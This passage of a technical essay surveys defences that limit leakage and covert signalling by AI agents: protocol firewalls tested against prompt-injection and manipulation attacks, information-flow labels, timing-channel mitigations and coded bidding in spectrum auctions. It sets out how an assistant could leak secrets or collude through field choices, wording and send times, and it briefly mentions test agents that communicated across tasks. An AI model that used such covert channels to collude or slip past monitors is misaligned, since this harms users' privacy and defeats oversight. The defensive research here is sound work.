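The protocol has no field for pressure or flattery, so neither reaches the assistant. A hotel whose name contained instructions would appear only as a numbered label. The checking program also limits the damage if an outside agent manipulates the converting model, but it cannot catch a permitted value that is wrong, such as a false price.

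The other filter, the Data Abstraction Firewall, sits between the assistant and the user's records. When the assistant looks something up, a separate language model rewrites the result according to rules for that kind of task. It might replace a home address with "the Paris area", an exact age with "adult", and a list of medicines with a note that the user has a food allergy. This model receives the record and the rules, but not the assistant's question or anything the outside agent wrote. Abdelnabi and colleagues put the filter there because a filter on the assistant's replies would have to work on text that the outside agent might already have influenced.

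Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the rules for both filters from recorded conversations. It derived the list of fields only from harmless conversations, because conversations containing attacks might have added fields that no booking needs, such as a full medical history. For the abstraction rules, it compared harmless conversations with attacks to learn where to set the limits. The resulting protocols each had 112 to 217 fields.

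The researchers tested the design on 864 attacks in travel planning, real estate and insurance. In privacy attacks, the outside agent tried to get information that the task did not require. In security attacks, it tried to change the user's plans or make the assistant misuse its tools. The researchers used four models from 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each run, one model played both the assistant and the outside agent, and GPT-5 judged the outcome against prepared criteria.

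Across the three domains, the firewalls cut the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 84.7 to 10.2 per cent and of security attacks from 60.4 to 3.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 still disclosed the targeted information in 16.8 per cent of privacy attacks, down from 72.9 per cent.

In travel planning, the researchers also tested each firewall separately with GPT-5.

| Defence | Successful privacy attacks | Successful security attacks |
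|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Data abstraction only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Language conversion only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

Conversion alone prevented more privacy attacks than abstraction alone, although it hides none of the user's data from the assistant. It works by removing the persuasion that leads the assistant to disclose the data, so it would not help against an assistant that leaks data deliberately. The difference between 1.1 and 3.3 per cent for security attacks is well within the margin of error.

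### The comparison with AirGapAgent

AirGapAgent, which Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a simpler form of data minimisation, the practice of giving a system only the data its task requires. A language model decides whether each item of the user's data is relevant to the task, and the assistant gets the whole item if it is relevant and none of it otherwise.

Abdelnabi and colleagues compared their two firewalls with their own adaptation of AirGapAgent, using GPT-5 in travel planning. Privacy attacks succeeded 67.3 per cent of the time against AirGapAgent and 5.5 per cent against the firewalls. The firewalls did worst on data that was private but useful for the task, where attacks succeeded 23.8 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for AirGapAgent. A relevance filter has to pass such data in full, but abstraction can pass a less precise version.

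The comparison favours the firewalls in two ways. First, it used the same two fictional users whose conversations had supplied the firewall rules. This probably made little difference, because in a separate test with GPT-5 the success rate was 6.4 per cent for those users and 9.1 per cent for two others. Second, and more importantly, the firewalls also converted the outside agent's language, which the adaptation of AirGapAgent did not do. The gap of 62 percentage points therefore combines the effects of abstraction and conversion, and the experiment does not show how much abstraction contributed.

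### Attacks that still succeeded

The researchers examined every remaining failure. In most of the privacy failures, the assistant shared the right kind of information in too much detail, such as "rock climbing and scuba diving" instead of "high-risk activities". In others, a permitted field contained more than its name suggested. For example, the insurance rules allowed recent claims, but the records described them in free text that included specific equipment and amounts.

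About three quarters of the security failures were attempts by the outside agent to sell the user something unnecessary, mostly in insurance. An unwanted add-on is a valid product with a valid price, so it passes every check. In the remaining failures, the assistant made the mistake on its own. One user asked it to tell a manager only the dates when the user would be unavailable, but it also included details of the user's holiday.

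These attacks tested whether an outside agent could persuade an honest assistant to disclose data or change its plans. They did not test an assistant that chooses its messages in order to signal. The converter restricts only incoming messages, so such an assistant could still signal through its own wording.

A closed list of fields can also leave a lot of capacity for covert messages, even in the direction that the converter restricts. If a message can include or omit each of 112 fields independently, the choice of fields alone can carry 112 bits. The list keeps out persuasion, but a defender who also wants a low bound on leakage needs a much shorter list.

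Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of region, family, allergies, accessibility needs, budget and unavailable dates may identify a person even if each is vague, but they do not calculate how much the disclosed fields reveal together. If these six fields had 16, 8, 16, 4, 8 and 64 possible values, together they could carry up to 22 bits, enough in principle to single out one person among about four million. The real figure would be lower because some values are more common than others and some tend to occur together, but a defender cannot assume that six vague answers are safe.

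### Why withholding data works on every channel

Withholding data is a more general defence than normalisation. An assistant that does not have the data cannot leak it through any channel, whereas normalisation closes only the channels that the defender has found.

Let S be the secret, D the data that the assistant receives, and M everything that the hotel can observe, including order, timing and any channel missing from the analyst's list. If the assistant has no other source of information about S, then M can depend on S only through D. A standard result called the data-processing inequality gives

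I(S;M) ≤ I(S;D) ≤ H(D).

The earlier 5-bit secret combined the diagnosis with the range of the user's maximum price. If ordinary software gives the assistant only one of four price bands, the hotel can learn at most 2 bits about the secret. This limit holds for any number of messages, and calculating it doesn't require estimating any channel's capacity.

The condition is hard to meet because the assistant may learn the secret in other ways. Removing the diagnosis from the user's profile does little good if her calendar shows an appointment at a cancer clinic, or if she has mentioned the treatment in conversation.

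A defender can limit what the conversation reveals by dividing the work between two models. One talks to the user and fills in a form with the three fields. The other receives only the form and makes the booking. The hotel can then learn at most the 6 bits on the form in total, plus whatever the time of the handover reveals, whereas ten normalised messages from a single assistant could reveal 90 bits. But each correction to the form can reveal up to 6 more bits, so the booking model must not be able to request new forms freely.

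The Data Abstraction Firewall does not provide such a bound. Another language model rewrites the records, and the researchers describe no deterministic check on its output like the one for incoming messages. The assistant receives any detail that model leaves in. For a bound, the defender needs ordinary software that accepts only listed values, as in the form.

### Labels on the assistant's data

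Other researchers attach labels to data and check them before the assistant acts. Most of this work is a response to prompt injection, but the labels can also limit who receives confidential data.

In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, one language model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A separate model reads outside content and must return its answers in a set format. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and the system checks these records before it runs any tool. Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL completed 67 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, which tests agents on office work, banking and travel booking while they face prompt injection.

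Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL's checks do not by themselves stop leaks through how often a step repeats, whether an error occurs or how long the plan takes. All three can depend on confidential data even if no tool receives that data directly. They recommend capping repetitions, combining repeated calls, returning errors in the same form as successes and making operations take constant time. They did not test how much these measures would reduce leakage.

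*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that applies Denning's lattice to agents. A label records whether data is trustworthy and who may read it. Anything the model writes takes on the labels of everything the model has read so far. So if the travel assistant reads a diagnosis that only the user may see, FIDES will block all the assistant's later messages to the hotel, including harmless ones.

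To avoid this, FIDES can keep a value in a variable and show the assistant only the variable's name. The assistant can then continue booking without access to the diagnosis, so this part of the design also works by withholding data. If the assistant needs information about a hidden value, it can query a separate model that has no tools.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It prevents a program from passing confidential data directly to the wrong reader, but an observer can still learn something from the choice and order of the agent's tool calls. Their model does not cover timing or the length of network packets. They considered noninterference too restrictive because an agent that had read anything confidential could then hardly use a tool with publicly visible effects.

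FIDES can also restrict the type of an answer. Its labels rank types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a list to free text. A policy can then allow a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted document because the document can influence the agent by only 1 bit. The same approach could permit partial disclosures such as a price band, which Denning's original lattice could not express.

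These type labels do not track how much information several answers carry together. Combining two yes-or-no labels in the lattice gives another yes-or-no label, although two such answers can carry 2 bits and twenty can carry 20. A defender who uses narrow types to bound leakage therefore has to count the answers separately. The published tests also do not show how well narrow types work, because Costa and colleagues left those types out as unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

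With its policies enabled, FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack that would have violated them, but it also completed fewer tasks. With GPT-4o and no attacks, an unprotected agent completed an average of 84 per cent of the tasks across the four test environments, FIDES completed 50 per cent, and an ordinary agent under similar policies completed 42 per cent. With the stronger model o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are now old, and current ones may lose fewer tasks, but no model can complete a task if the policy forbids a step the task requires.

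Both CaMeL and FIDES work best when the user's request determines what the agent should do. Abdelnabi and colleagues object that this assumption fails in a negotiation, where the assistant's next step must depend on what the other agent offers. Labels also protect only data that someone has labelled. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of the company's agent software and warned that the system treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label a medical database, FIDES would not stop the agent from sending its contents anywhere.

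### The channels that AgenticOS leaves open

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Tencent, proposes an operating system for agents in which an agent declares in advance what its task requires and gets only those abilities. The agent cannot open files or network connections itself, so it sends structured requests to a gateway, which checks them and carries them out. The paper says that this design cannot eliminate covert channels and lists four that remain.

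| Channel | What the agent can vary | Proposed mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The interval between requests | Sending requests in fixed time windows |
| Size | The length of a valid output | Padding outputs into blocks of a fixed size |
| Presence | Whether it makes a request at all | General limits on rates and budgets |
| Content selection | The wording or order of a valid output | Fixed schemas, listed values or templates |

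This list matches the travel example closely. Templates would fix the order of the amenities but leave content selection possible through the choice of field values. Zhao and colleagues expect their measures to make the remaining capacity hard to exploit in practice, but they give no figure for it. They measured none of the four channels because AgenticOS is a conceptual design.

### Tasks that need free text

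A guest may need to tell the hotel something that no field covers. If the protocol adds a remarks field of 200 characters, each chosen from 95 printable characters, that field can carry about 1,314 bits. This is almost 150 times the limit for a normalised request, so adding the field cancels the benefit of restricting the other fields.

Free text is also much harder to normalise. No specification defines which differences between two sentences matter to the reader, so a warden has no objective rule for rewriting them. A defender could have another language model paraphrase each remark, which might disrupt some signals. But the paraphrase has to preserve the meaning, so the sender can still encode a signal in the choice of what to say.

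Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) say in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that agents need free-form communication to handle a wide range of tasks, although it also makes secret collusion possible. Abdelnabi and colleagues likewise expect their converter to work best in fields such as travel and insurance, where most values fit on a list. Programming and open-ended collaboration would need many more free-text fields. The system would have to replace the text in those fields with labels, which might remove information the assistant needs.

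Their own results show little loss of performance in travel planning. With the firewalls, GPT-5's average plan rating under privacy attacks rose from 8.07 to 8.42, while the share of required goals it met fell from 96.6 to 95.6 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell further, from 90.5 to 86.7 per cent. But the assistant could still write freely to the outside agent in these tests, so the results do not show how much performance would drop if messages were restricted in both directions.

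For bookings, a list of standard remarks may be a good compromise. A choice among 256 phrases, such as a request for a cot or a warning about a late arrival, adds 8 bits. That nearly doubles the capacity of a request, but free text would add far more. If the user picks the phrase from a menu, the assistant gains no new way to signal. In the rare case that no phrase fits, she can write to the hotel herself.

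## Controlling when messages are sent

Ordinary software can put the five amenities in alphabetical order without changing what the hotel learns about the booking. Sending times are harder to standardise, because a designer can't remove them from a protocol the way they can remove a field. Software that relays the assistant's messages can delay a request, but it can't send one that the assistant hasn't finished. Useful work also takes varying amounts of time, so making every request take equally long means making them all as slow as the slowest.

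There is also in principle no limit to how much a system can reveal through the timing of a single network packet, as Zhang, Askarov and Myers point out in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*.

### Two clocks

*An analysis of covert timing channels* (Wray, 1991) treats a timing channel as a comparison of two clocks, where a clock is any series of events that the receiver can observe. The sender can change the pace of one clock, and the receiver measures it against the other, the reference clock. When the travel assistant varies its sending times, the arriving requests are the first clock and the hotel computer's clock is the reference.

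Neither series has to come from a real clock. In the disk channel mentioned earlier, where the receiver observes only which of two reads finishes first, each read serves as a clock for the other. Wray questioned the division of covert channels into storage and timing channels because some have features of both. In a later version of the paper, Wray (1992) argued that this analysis and Kemmerer's shared resource matrix could together find every channel in a computer system.

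The model also shows that a defender can intervene by making the reference clock less accurate, making the other series of events more regular, or stopping the sender from affecting those events.

### Fuzzy time in the VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, where Wray worked, designed the VAX security kernel to run several virtual machines on one computer and to meet the requirements of A1, the highest class in the 1985 criteria. The computer's processors shared a bus, which connected them to memory. A program that used the bus heavily slowed down programs on the other processors, and a Trojan horse could exploit this to leak more than 1,000 bits per second. Under the 1985 guideline, a tenth of that rate was too fast for a secure system.

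The developers wanted to use standard hardware, so they could not redesign the bus. Wei-Ming Hu instead developed fuzzy time, a set of techniques that add noise to every clock a program can use. In *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, Gray explains that the kernel intercepts events that could serve as a clock, such as timer signals and notices that a disk has finished a task. It holds these events until the next tick of a clock that ticks at random intervals, averaging 20 milliseconds, and then delivers them together. A program that reads the time of day gets the time of the last tick, rounded to a tenth of a second.

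The receiver then gets about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000 or more. A sender could use more levels of bus traffic to compensate, but doubling the number of levels adds only one bit per reading, whereas halving the number of readings halves the bit rate. Each processor also has its own random clock, so the sender cannot tell when the receiver takes a reading.

Hu reported that fuzzy time cut the leak to less than 10 bits per second. That figure is still ten times the rate that the guideline considered acceptable in most settings. Gray learned from Hu and Wray that the team got it by writing a sending and a receiving program and measuring how fast they could communicate. Such a test shows that the channel's capacity is at least as high as the measured rate, but it doesn't give an upper limit, because better programs might communicate faster.

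Gray tried to calculate the capacity but could not. Even for a tenth of a second, the calculation involves finding the best probabilities for 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of signals. Trostle (1993) analysed a model of a system with fuzzy time and found a channel of roughly 50 bits per second, or about one bit per tick. Trostle suggested closing or slowing such channels by changing how the system schedules programs.

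Fuzzy time took only 5 to 6 per cent of processor time on benchmarks, according to a 1991 retrospective on the kernel by Paul Karger and colleagues, which Gray quotes. But every request to a disk or network waits for one tick on its way out and another on its way back, and nobody had measured the effect on response times. Programs that need accurate time, such as those controlling machinery, may not work at all. The random clocks also used more than 1,400 random bits per second, and the developers accepted a lower-quality random number generator to produce them fast enough. If an attacker can predict the ticks, fuzzy time loses much of its effect.

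Gray proposed an alternative whose effect can be calculated. Every 10 milliseconds, the bus switches at random between letting the processors compete for it as usual and giving each a fixed turn, even if that processor has nothing to do. During fixed turns, no processor can slow another, so the channel's capacity is zero. If the receiver can distinguish 100 levels of traffic, the capacity is about 663 bits per second multiplied by the share of time in which the processors compete. Keeping it below 10 bits per second would mean allowing competition only 1.5 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, each of n processors could use at most 1/n of the bus. The design also needs special hardware and protects only the bus, whereas fuzzy time slows every timing channel in the system.

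Cloud computing revived interest in fuzzy time because customers' virtual machines share hardware. *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen* (Vattikonda, Das and Shacham, 2011) revisited the idea for Xen, a program that runs many virtual machines on one computer. Browser makers have also reduced the precision of the clocks that web pages can read, but researchers showed that pages could build their own clocks from other events, as Wray's broad definition of a clock would suggest.

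Fuzzy time does not help the travel assistant's user, because the hotel's agent runs on the hotel's computer and reads that computer's clock. It is more relevant to a company that runs many agents on its machines and wants to isolate them, as OpenAI tried to do with the test agents that communicated across tasks.

### The Pump

If a defender cannot alter the receiver's clock, they can make the events it measures more regular. The US Naval Research Laboratory developed a device called the Pump to do this for messages from a less secret system, Low, to a more secret one, High. The policy allows information to flow only from Low to High, but Low still needs an acknowledgement of each message to determine whether to resend it. A Trojan horse on High can signal to Low by varying how quickly it acknowledges messages.

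*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) considers two ways to send messages without acknowledgements. If Low writes its messages directly into High's memory, Low receives no notice of errors. If High instead reads messages from Low's memory, Low may delete a message before High has read it.

The Pump sits between the two systems. It stores each message from Low in a buffer, sends Low an acknowledgement, and then delivers the message to High, which acknowledges it separately. While the buffer has space, High's delay on any one message does not directly affect Low. But if the buffer fills, Low has to wait until High accepts a message, and High can send Low information by varying how long that wait lasts.

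The Pump keeps its buffer from filling up by delaying its acknowledgements to Low so that, on average, they take about as long as High's recent ones. Longer delays would leave High waiting for messages, while shorter ones would let Low send messages faster than High could accept them.

The Pump also randomizes the length of each delay. Kang and Moskowitz chose an exponential distribution, which has no maximum. If there were a maximum, Low would know that any longer delay came from High.

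Let O be the fixed time needed to handle one acknowledgement and n the number of messages that the buffer can hold. Kang and Moskowitz give these worst-case limits on the channel's capacity:

- without the added delays, 1/O bits per unit of time;
- with them, 1/(nO) bits per unit of time.

If handling an acknowledgement takes 10 milliseconds and the buffer holds 100 messages, the limit falls from 100 bits per second to 1.

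The Pump barely reduces performance in normal use, because Low could not usefully send messages faster than High accepts them. A Trojan horse that slows High down to send a signal also raises High's average response time, which slows the Trojan horse's later signals.

Kang and Moskowitz did not fully prove the limit for the Pump. They considered three ways of exploiting the channel. For one of them, in which High signals only by changing the average, they said a full analysis would be complicated, and they relied partly on judgement. Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2012), including Kang and Moskowitz, later modelled the Pump as a communication system with feedback and derived an upper bound for certain situations. The laboratory built the device, and *The Pump*, by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, describes difficulties in manufacturing and certifying it.

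Software between the assistant and the hotel could use the same idea to acknowledge the hotel's offers, which would hide from the hotel how long the assistant took to receive each one. But the hotel also needs an answer to its offer, and the assistant could still signal through the time it takes to answer. Averaging over many messages also wouldn't give much protection in a booking of only ten messages.

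### Predictive mitigation

*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposes a mitigator that delays a program's outputs to limit how much information their timing leaks. The limit can be set at any level, but a lower limit reduces performance more. It treats the program as a black box, so a defender could use it with a language model without knowing how the model works.

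The mitigator predicts when each output will be ready and releases it at the predicted time. If an output is ready early, the mitigator holds it until then. If an output is late, the prediction has failed, and the mitigator switches to a slower schedule. An observer can already work out the scheduled release times, so the only new information they get from the timing is when predictions failed.

Suppose each of the travel assistant's requests is predicted to be ready one minute after the hotel's last reply. Each time a request isn't ready by the predicted time, the prediction doubles for that request and all later ones, from one minute to two, then four, then eight. If the assistant never takes more than eight minutes, it can miss at most three predictions. Up to three misses can occur among ten requests in 286 ways, so timing can reveal at most log₂ 286 ≈ 8.2 bits in the whole exchange.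 If the assistant could instead choose among eight sending times for every request, timing could reveal 30 bits.

A miss can greatly delay the exchange. If the first request takes five minutes to prepare, it leaves after eight minutes, and each of the other nine leaves eight minutes after the hotel's previous reply. The exchange then takes at least 80 minutes instead of 10.

Returning to the one-minute schedule for each new booking would allow another 8.2 bits each time, or 98 bits over twelve bookings. Keeping the slower schedule would limit the total for all twelve to 18.2 bits, but after three misses the user would wait eight minutes for every request.

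Zhang and colleagues extended the method to services that answer requests from many clients. Their mitigator can base its predictions on any public information, such as a request's arrival time and type. Each type has its own schedule and an allowance of missed predictions. A type is slowed only by its own misses until it uses up its allowance, and then by the misses of every type. This protects requests with regular timing from the effects of irregular ones.

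Let M be the number of requests, R the number of types, l the number of misses allowed for each type, and T the longest time that a request can take. The limit on leakage, in bits, is

log₂(M + 1) × [(R − 1)(l + 1) + log₂(T + 1) + 1].

The expression in square brackets limits the number of periods between failed predictions. The observer learns only how many outputs each period contained. This number is between 0 and M, so it carries at most log₂(M + 1) bits. If nothing else changes, the limit on leaked information therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of requests.

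Zhang and colleagues tested the method by placing a mitigator between a browser and real websites. One page generated 49 requests, which they grouped into types in different ways, allowing five misses per type. The bounds below for 2 and 49 types are approximate values from the formula.

| Request types | Effect on loading time | Most that timing can reveal in 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Almost three times as long | A few hundred bits |
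| 7 | About 30 per cent longer | 850 bits |
| 49 | About 30 per cent longer | About 5,000 bits |

With seven types, the limit is less than a hundredth of a bit per request. But the formula works best for large numbers of requests. For ten requests of a single type, each taking up to 300 seconds, it gives a limit of about 32 bits, which is more than the assistant could reveal by choosing among eight sending times. For a short exchange, a defender can usually get a tighter limit by counting the possible patterns of misses.

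### What the seL4 proof leaves out

A defender can also try to stop the sender from affecting the receiver's events. seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating system core that leaves most services to ordinary programs. The paper *seL4* (Murray et al., 2013) presented the first machine-checked proof that the code of a general-purpose kernel controls how information flows between programs. The proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C, not just a model of its design. It establishes a form of the noninterference that Rushby studied, in which information can travel between parts of the system only by permitted routes.

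The theorem applies to systems with a single processor core and does not cover timing channels, according to slides by NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute where the team worked. *seL4* assumes that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and boot code work correctly.

The proof does not cover timing because it deals with the values that programs can observe, and the time a program takes depends on hardware that the C code does not describe. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When one program fills the cache, it pushes out another program's data, which slows the other program down. The second program can then learn what the first was doing from how long its reads take, even if every value it reads is what the proof requires.

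Cock, Ge and colleagues therefore measured timing channels, which they called "the last mile for confidentiality", collecting 2,000 hours of observations on seL4. They studied a channel through the cache and a remote attack that used the running time of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They tested several defences, including giving programs separate parts of the cache and releasing a server's responses at predetermined times. A gateway could also release an agent's messages at predetermined times.

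### Partitioning and resetting hardware

*Time Protection* (2018) proposed that an operating system isolate programs in time, much as it already prevents them from reading each other's memory. The system does this by dividing or resetting the hardware that programs share.

Several processor cores may use a large cache at the same time, so the operating system divides the cache between security domains, which are groups of programs that it isolates from each other. It chooses memory locations for each domain so that different domains use different parts of the cache. Each domain also gets its own copy of most of the kernel, because shared kernel code could leave traces in the cache.

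Other hardware, such as the smallest caches and the circuits that predict which instruction comes next, serves one program at a time. The operating system resets this hardware before switching to another domain. The reset time can depend on what the last program did, so the system waits until a fixed time has passed before starting the next program.

Each domain therefore has less cache, has to reload data after every switch, and loses time to the fixed delay. Software can close the channel only if the processor provides a way to divide or reset every shared component that affects timing.

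*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) mathematically described time protection and the hardware it depends on, in a form researchers can link to seL4's existing proofs about storage channels. Linking them would extend the proofs to timing, as long as real processors behave as the description assumes. Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security* still describes timing channels as outside the group's information-flow proofs "for now".

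The same approach could limit leaks between agents that use the same hosted model. A provider that stores earlier results to speed up later requests could keep a separate store for each customer or clear the store between customers, though either would mean repeating some work. Only the provider can make this change. A gateway that controls when the assistant sends messages to the hotel does not affect how quickly another customer's agent gets replies from the model.

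### One message per window

The user's side can regulate the timing of messages to the hotel without changing any hardware. It can route all of the assistant's messages through a software gateway that sends exactly one message at the end of each fixed time window. The gateway sends a request if the assistant has one ready, and otherwise sends a dummy message of the same length that contains no request. Zhao and colleagues proposed fixed windows of this kind for AgenticOS.

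If the assistant fills every window, it can't choose when to send, so the 3 timing bits disappear. If the order of the amenities is also fixed, each request can carry only the 6 bits from its three fields. Ten requests can then carry at most 60 bits, down from 159 in the original protocol.

Longer windows cause longer delays. Suppose the assistant takes 20 seconds to prepare each request and the hotel takes 5 seconds to reply. Without windows, the tenth request leaves after about four minutes. With one-minute windows it leaves after 10 minutes, and with ten-minute windows after 100 minutes. Longer windows do not reduce the leakage further if the assistant was already sending a request in every shorter window.

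Some tasks allow the assistant to send several requests at once. If it wants to compare ten different combinations of room, price and arrival time, the gateway can sort them and send them all in one window. The hotel then learns which ten of the 64 combinations the assistant chose, but not the order in which it chose them. There are about 151 billion possible selections, so the batch can carry at most 37.1 bits, instead of 60 for ten separate requests. With ten-minute windows, the batch also leaves 90 minutes sooner than the last of ten separate requests would. But the assistant cannot use one answer to decide what to ask next, so batching does not suit a negotiation.

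### Missed windows, errors and early endings

A dummy message hides a missed window from someone on the network who sees only encrypted traffic, but not from the hotel's agent, which reads the message and finds no request. If the assistant may skip windows freely, it can choose which of eight one-minute windows carries its request, and the hotel can again learn 3 bits from the timing.

The defender can prevent most of this by limiting the number of windows rather than the number of requests. If the exchange always ends after ten windows, and each window contains either one of 64 requests or a dummy, then each window has 65 possibilities. That is 6.02 bits per window, so the exchange can carry at most 60.2 bits. If the gateway instead gives the assistant up to twenty windows to send ten requests, the assistant can choose which windows to use in 184,756 ways. That adds 17.5 bits to the 60 in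 the requests.

A missed window can also leak information by accident. If the assistant takes longer when the user's records include a long medical history, the hotel may receive more dummy messages for these users than for other guests.

If the gateway passed on the error from an invalid request, the hotel would have another signal to observe. The gateway should therefore check each request before the window closes and send an ordinary dummy if the check fails, so that the hotel cannot distinguish an invalid request from a late one. The hotel can also cause errors, for example by reporting that no room is free. Any retry should then wait for the next window and count towards the limit of ten.

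Letting the assistant end the exchange early adds only about 0.02 bits to the limit for the hotel, but it can reveal more to an observer on the network. If the messages stop when the booking is complete, the observer learns which of the ten windows was the last, and this can carry 3.3 bits. The gateway can hide the stopping point by sending dummy messages through the tenth window.

The windows also do not control when the exchange begins. If the assistant can start it at any minute of the day, that choice alone can carry 10.5 bits. The user can remove this choice by starting the exchange herself or setting a fixed time for it.

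### Choosing a window for a language model

A short window works well for a program that always takes about the same time. A language model's response time varies with how much text it generates, how many tools it uses and how busy the provider's computers are, so the window has to be long enough for nearly all of the slow responses, even if most responses are quick.

Suppose that delays on different requests are independent and that 95 per cent of the assistant's requests are ready within a minute. With one-minute windows, all ten requests would be ready in time in about 60 per cent of honest exchanges (0.95¹⁰), and the other 40 per cent would miss at least one window. If 99.9 per cent of requests are ready within ten minutes, ten-minute windows would reduce the share that miss a window to about 1 per cent, but the user would wait 100 minutes for an exchange that might otherwise have taken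 four.

Under a strict limit of ten windows, a missed window also uses up one of the assistant's chances to send a request. A defender could allow a few extra windows and count the additional leakage. With up to twelve windows for ten requests, the gaps can fall in 66 ways, which adds 6 bits of leakage. If each window lasts one minute, the assistant could miss two windows and still finish within 12 minutes.

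Dummies add expense as well as delay. To hide when bookings take place, a gateway could send one message per user every minute, or 1,440 a day. A hotel's agent serving 10,000 such users would receive 14.4 million messages a day, nearly all of them dummies. Most defenders would probably send dummies only during a booking and accept that someone watching the network can see when it takes place.

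## Collusion through permitted bids and prices

The best evidence on how AI agents might collude comes from markets where companies coordinated through bids and prices that the rules allowed.

### Coded bids in the spectrum auctions

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sells licences to use radio frequencies. Between August 1996 and January 1997 it auctioned 1,479 licences for mobile phone services, three in each of 493 numbered markets. Bidding took place in rounds, and every licence stayed open until a round passed without a new bid. A bid could be any whole number of dollars above a minimum. After each round, the FCC published every bid and the name of the bidder.

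Some companies used the last three digits of a bid to name a market. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Omnipoint Corp* (1998) describes a contest between Omnipoint and NextWave for a licence in Toledo, which was market 444. Omnipoint bid on two licences that NextWave held elsewhere, with amounts ending in 444. The government read these bids as an offer to leave those markets if NextWave left Toledo. NextWave took back its two licences and stopped bidding for Toledo, although it would have paid more than Omnipoint's winning bid.

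A bidder who can freely choose the last three digits of a bid can use them to send almost 10 bits, enough to identify any of the 493 markets. Those digits add at most $999 to the bid, a small amount compared with Omnipoint's winning bid of about $1.5 million for Toledo.

Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, searched the auction's 23,157 bids for retaliation, in which a company bids on a licence only to punish a rival for competing elsewhere. They found 37 clear episodes, and in 23 of them the retaliating company identified the contested market in the digits of its bids. Just over 90 bids, about 0.4 per cent of the total, contained such a code, and only six of the 153 bidders retaliated regularly. The true numbers may be higher, because Cramton and Schwartz left out ambiguous cases.

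Retaliation worked about as often without coded digits as with them. The punishing company won the licence it wanted in 12 of the 23 episodes with codes and in 7 of the 14 without. Even without a code, the message is fairly clear when a company loses a licence to a rival and immediately bids on one the rival holds that it has never wanted itself. AT&T used a code early in the auction and then retaliated only without codes, perhaps to avoid attracting the FCC's attention.

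### What the signals gained

Cramton and Schwartz used the prices of other licences and features of each market to predict what the licences won through retaliation would have cost under normal competition. The winners paid a total of $12 million to $18 million less than predicted, in an auction that raised over $2 billion.

They thought this estimate missed most of the effect. Companies retaliate where competition is unusually fierce, so prices there may be high anyway. The threat of retaliation can also keep prices down in markets where nobody has to carry it out.

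They therefore compared the six regular signallers with everyone else. After allowing for differences between markets, the signallers paid $3.06 per resident on two of the three licences in each market, 31 per cent less than the $4.41 other bidders paid. On the third licence, which the FCC had reserved for smaller companies, the signallers paid $1.23, 16 per cent less than the $1.47 others paid. (The paper's percentages, 36 and 18, are larger because they divide each gap by the average of the two prices.) The six won about 40 per cent of the spectrum, so their total gain could have been large.

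This comparison does not prove that signalling caused the discount, because the six companies may have differed from the rest in other ways. Some separate evidence suggests that rivals were deterred. *Collusive Bidding*, a set of slides by Cramton and Schwartz, examines cases where one licence in a market cost at least 25 per cent more than a near-identical one. Rivals bid on the more expensive licence 31 per cent of the time when AT&T held the cheaper one, compared with 18 per cent when a small company held it.

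### Preset bids and hidden names

The FCC fined one bidder, Mercury, $650,000 for 13 coded bids, but dropped the fine because it had not given enough notice of the rule. In November 1998 the Department of Justice sued Mercury, Omnipoint and a third company. The settlements barred them for ten years from putting anything in a bid that identified a licence. The government did not seek damages from Omnipoint because it judged that a trial would cost too much and that it might lose.

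The FCC also changed the bidding software so that bidders picked an amount from a short menu, usually of nine, instead of typing one. This is normalisation applied to an auction, and it cuts the information in the amount to 3.2 bits. The change barely restricted honest bidders and even helped them, since several had accidentally bid ten times too much by typing an extra zero.

But bidders still chose which licences to bid on. Picking one licence out of 1,479 can carry 10.5 bits, and an auction cannot remove that choice. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) gives an example from 2006, when bidders were already using the menus. Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile for a licence covering Hawaii. T-Mobile then bid for a licence in Columbia, Missouri, which Cavalier had held for more than fifty rounds. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia and never bid on Hawaii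 again. T-Mobile made no other bid for Columbia in the auction.

The FCC had planned to hide bidders' names in that auction if competition looked weak. It measured competition at 3.04, just above the threshold of 3, so it published the names. In a 2008 auction, it hid bidders' names until the auction was over.

Bajari and Yeo compared four auctions held under different rules. They looked for bids well above the minimum, which can intimidate rivals, and for companies that raised their own winning bids, which makes no sense as ordinary bidding.

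| Auction | Permitted amounts | Names | Bids at the minimum | Bids more than 5% above it | Companies raising their own bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C block, 1995–96 | Any above the minimum | Public | 51.3% | 4.3% | 2.04% |
| Auction 35, 2000–01 | Nine | Public | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.23% |
| AWS-1, 2006 | Nine | Public | 98.5% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
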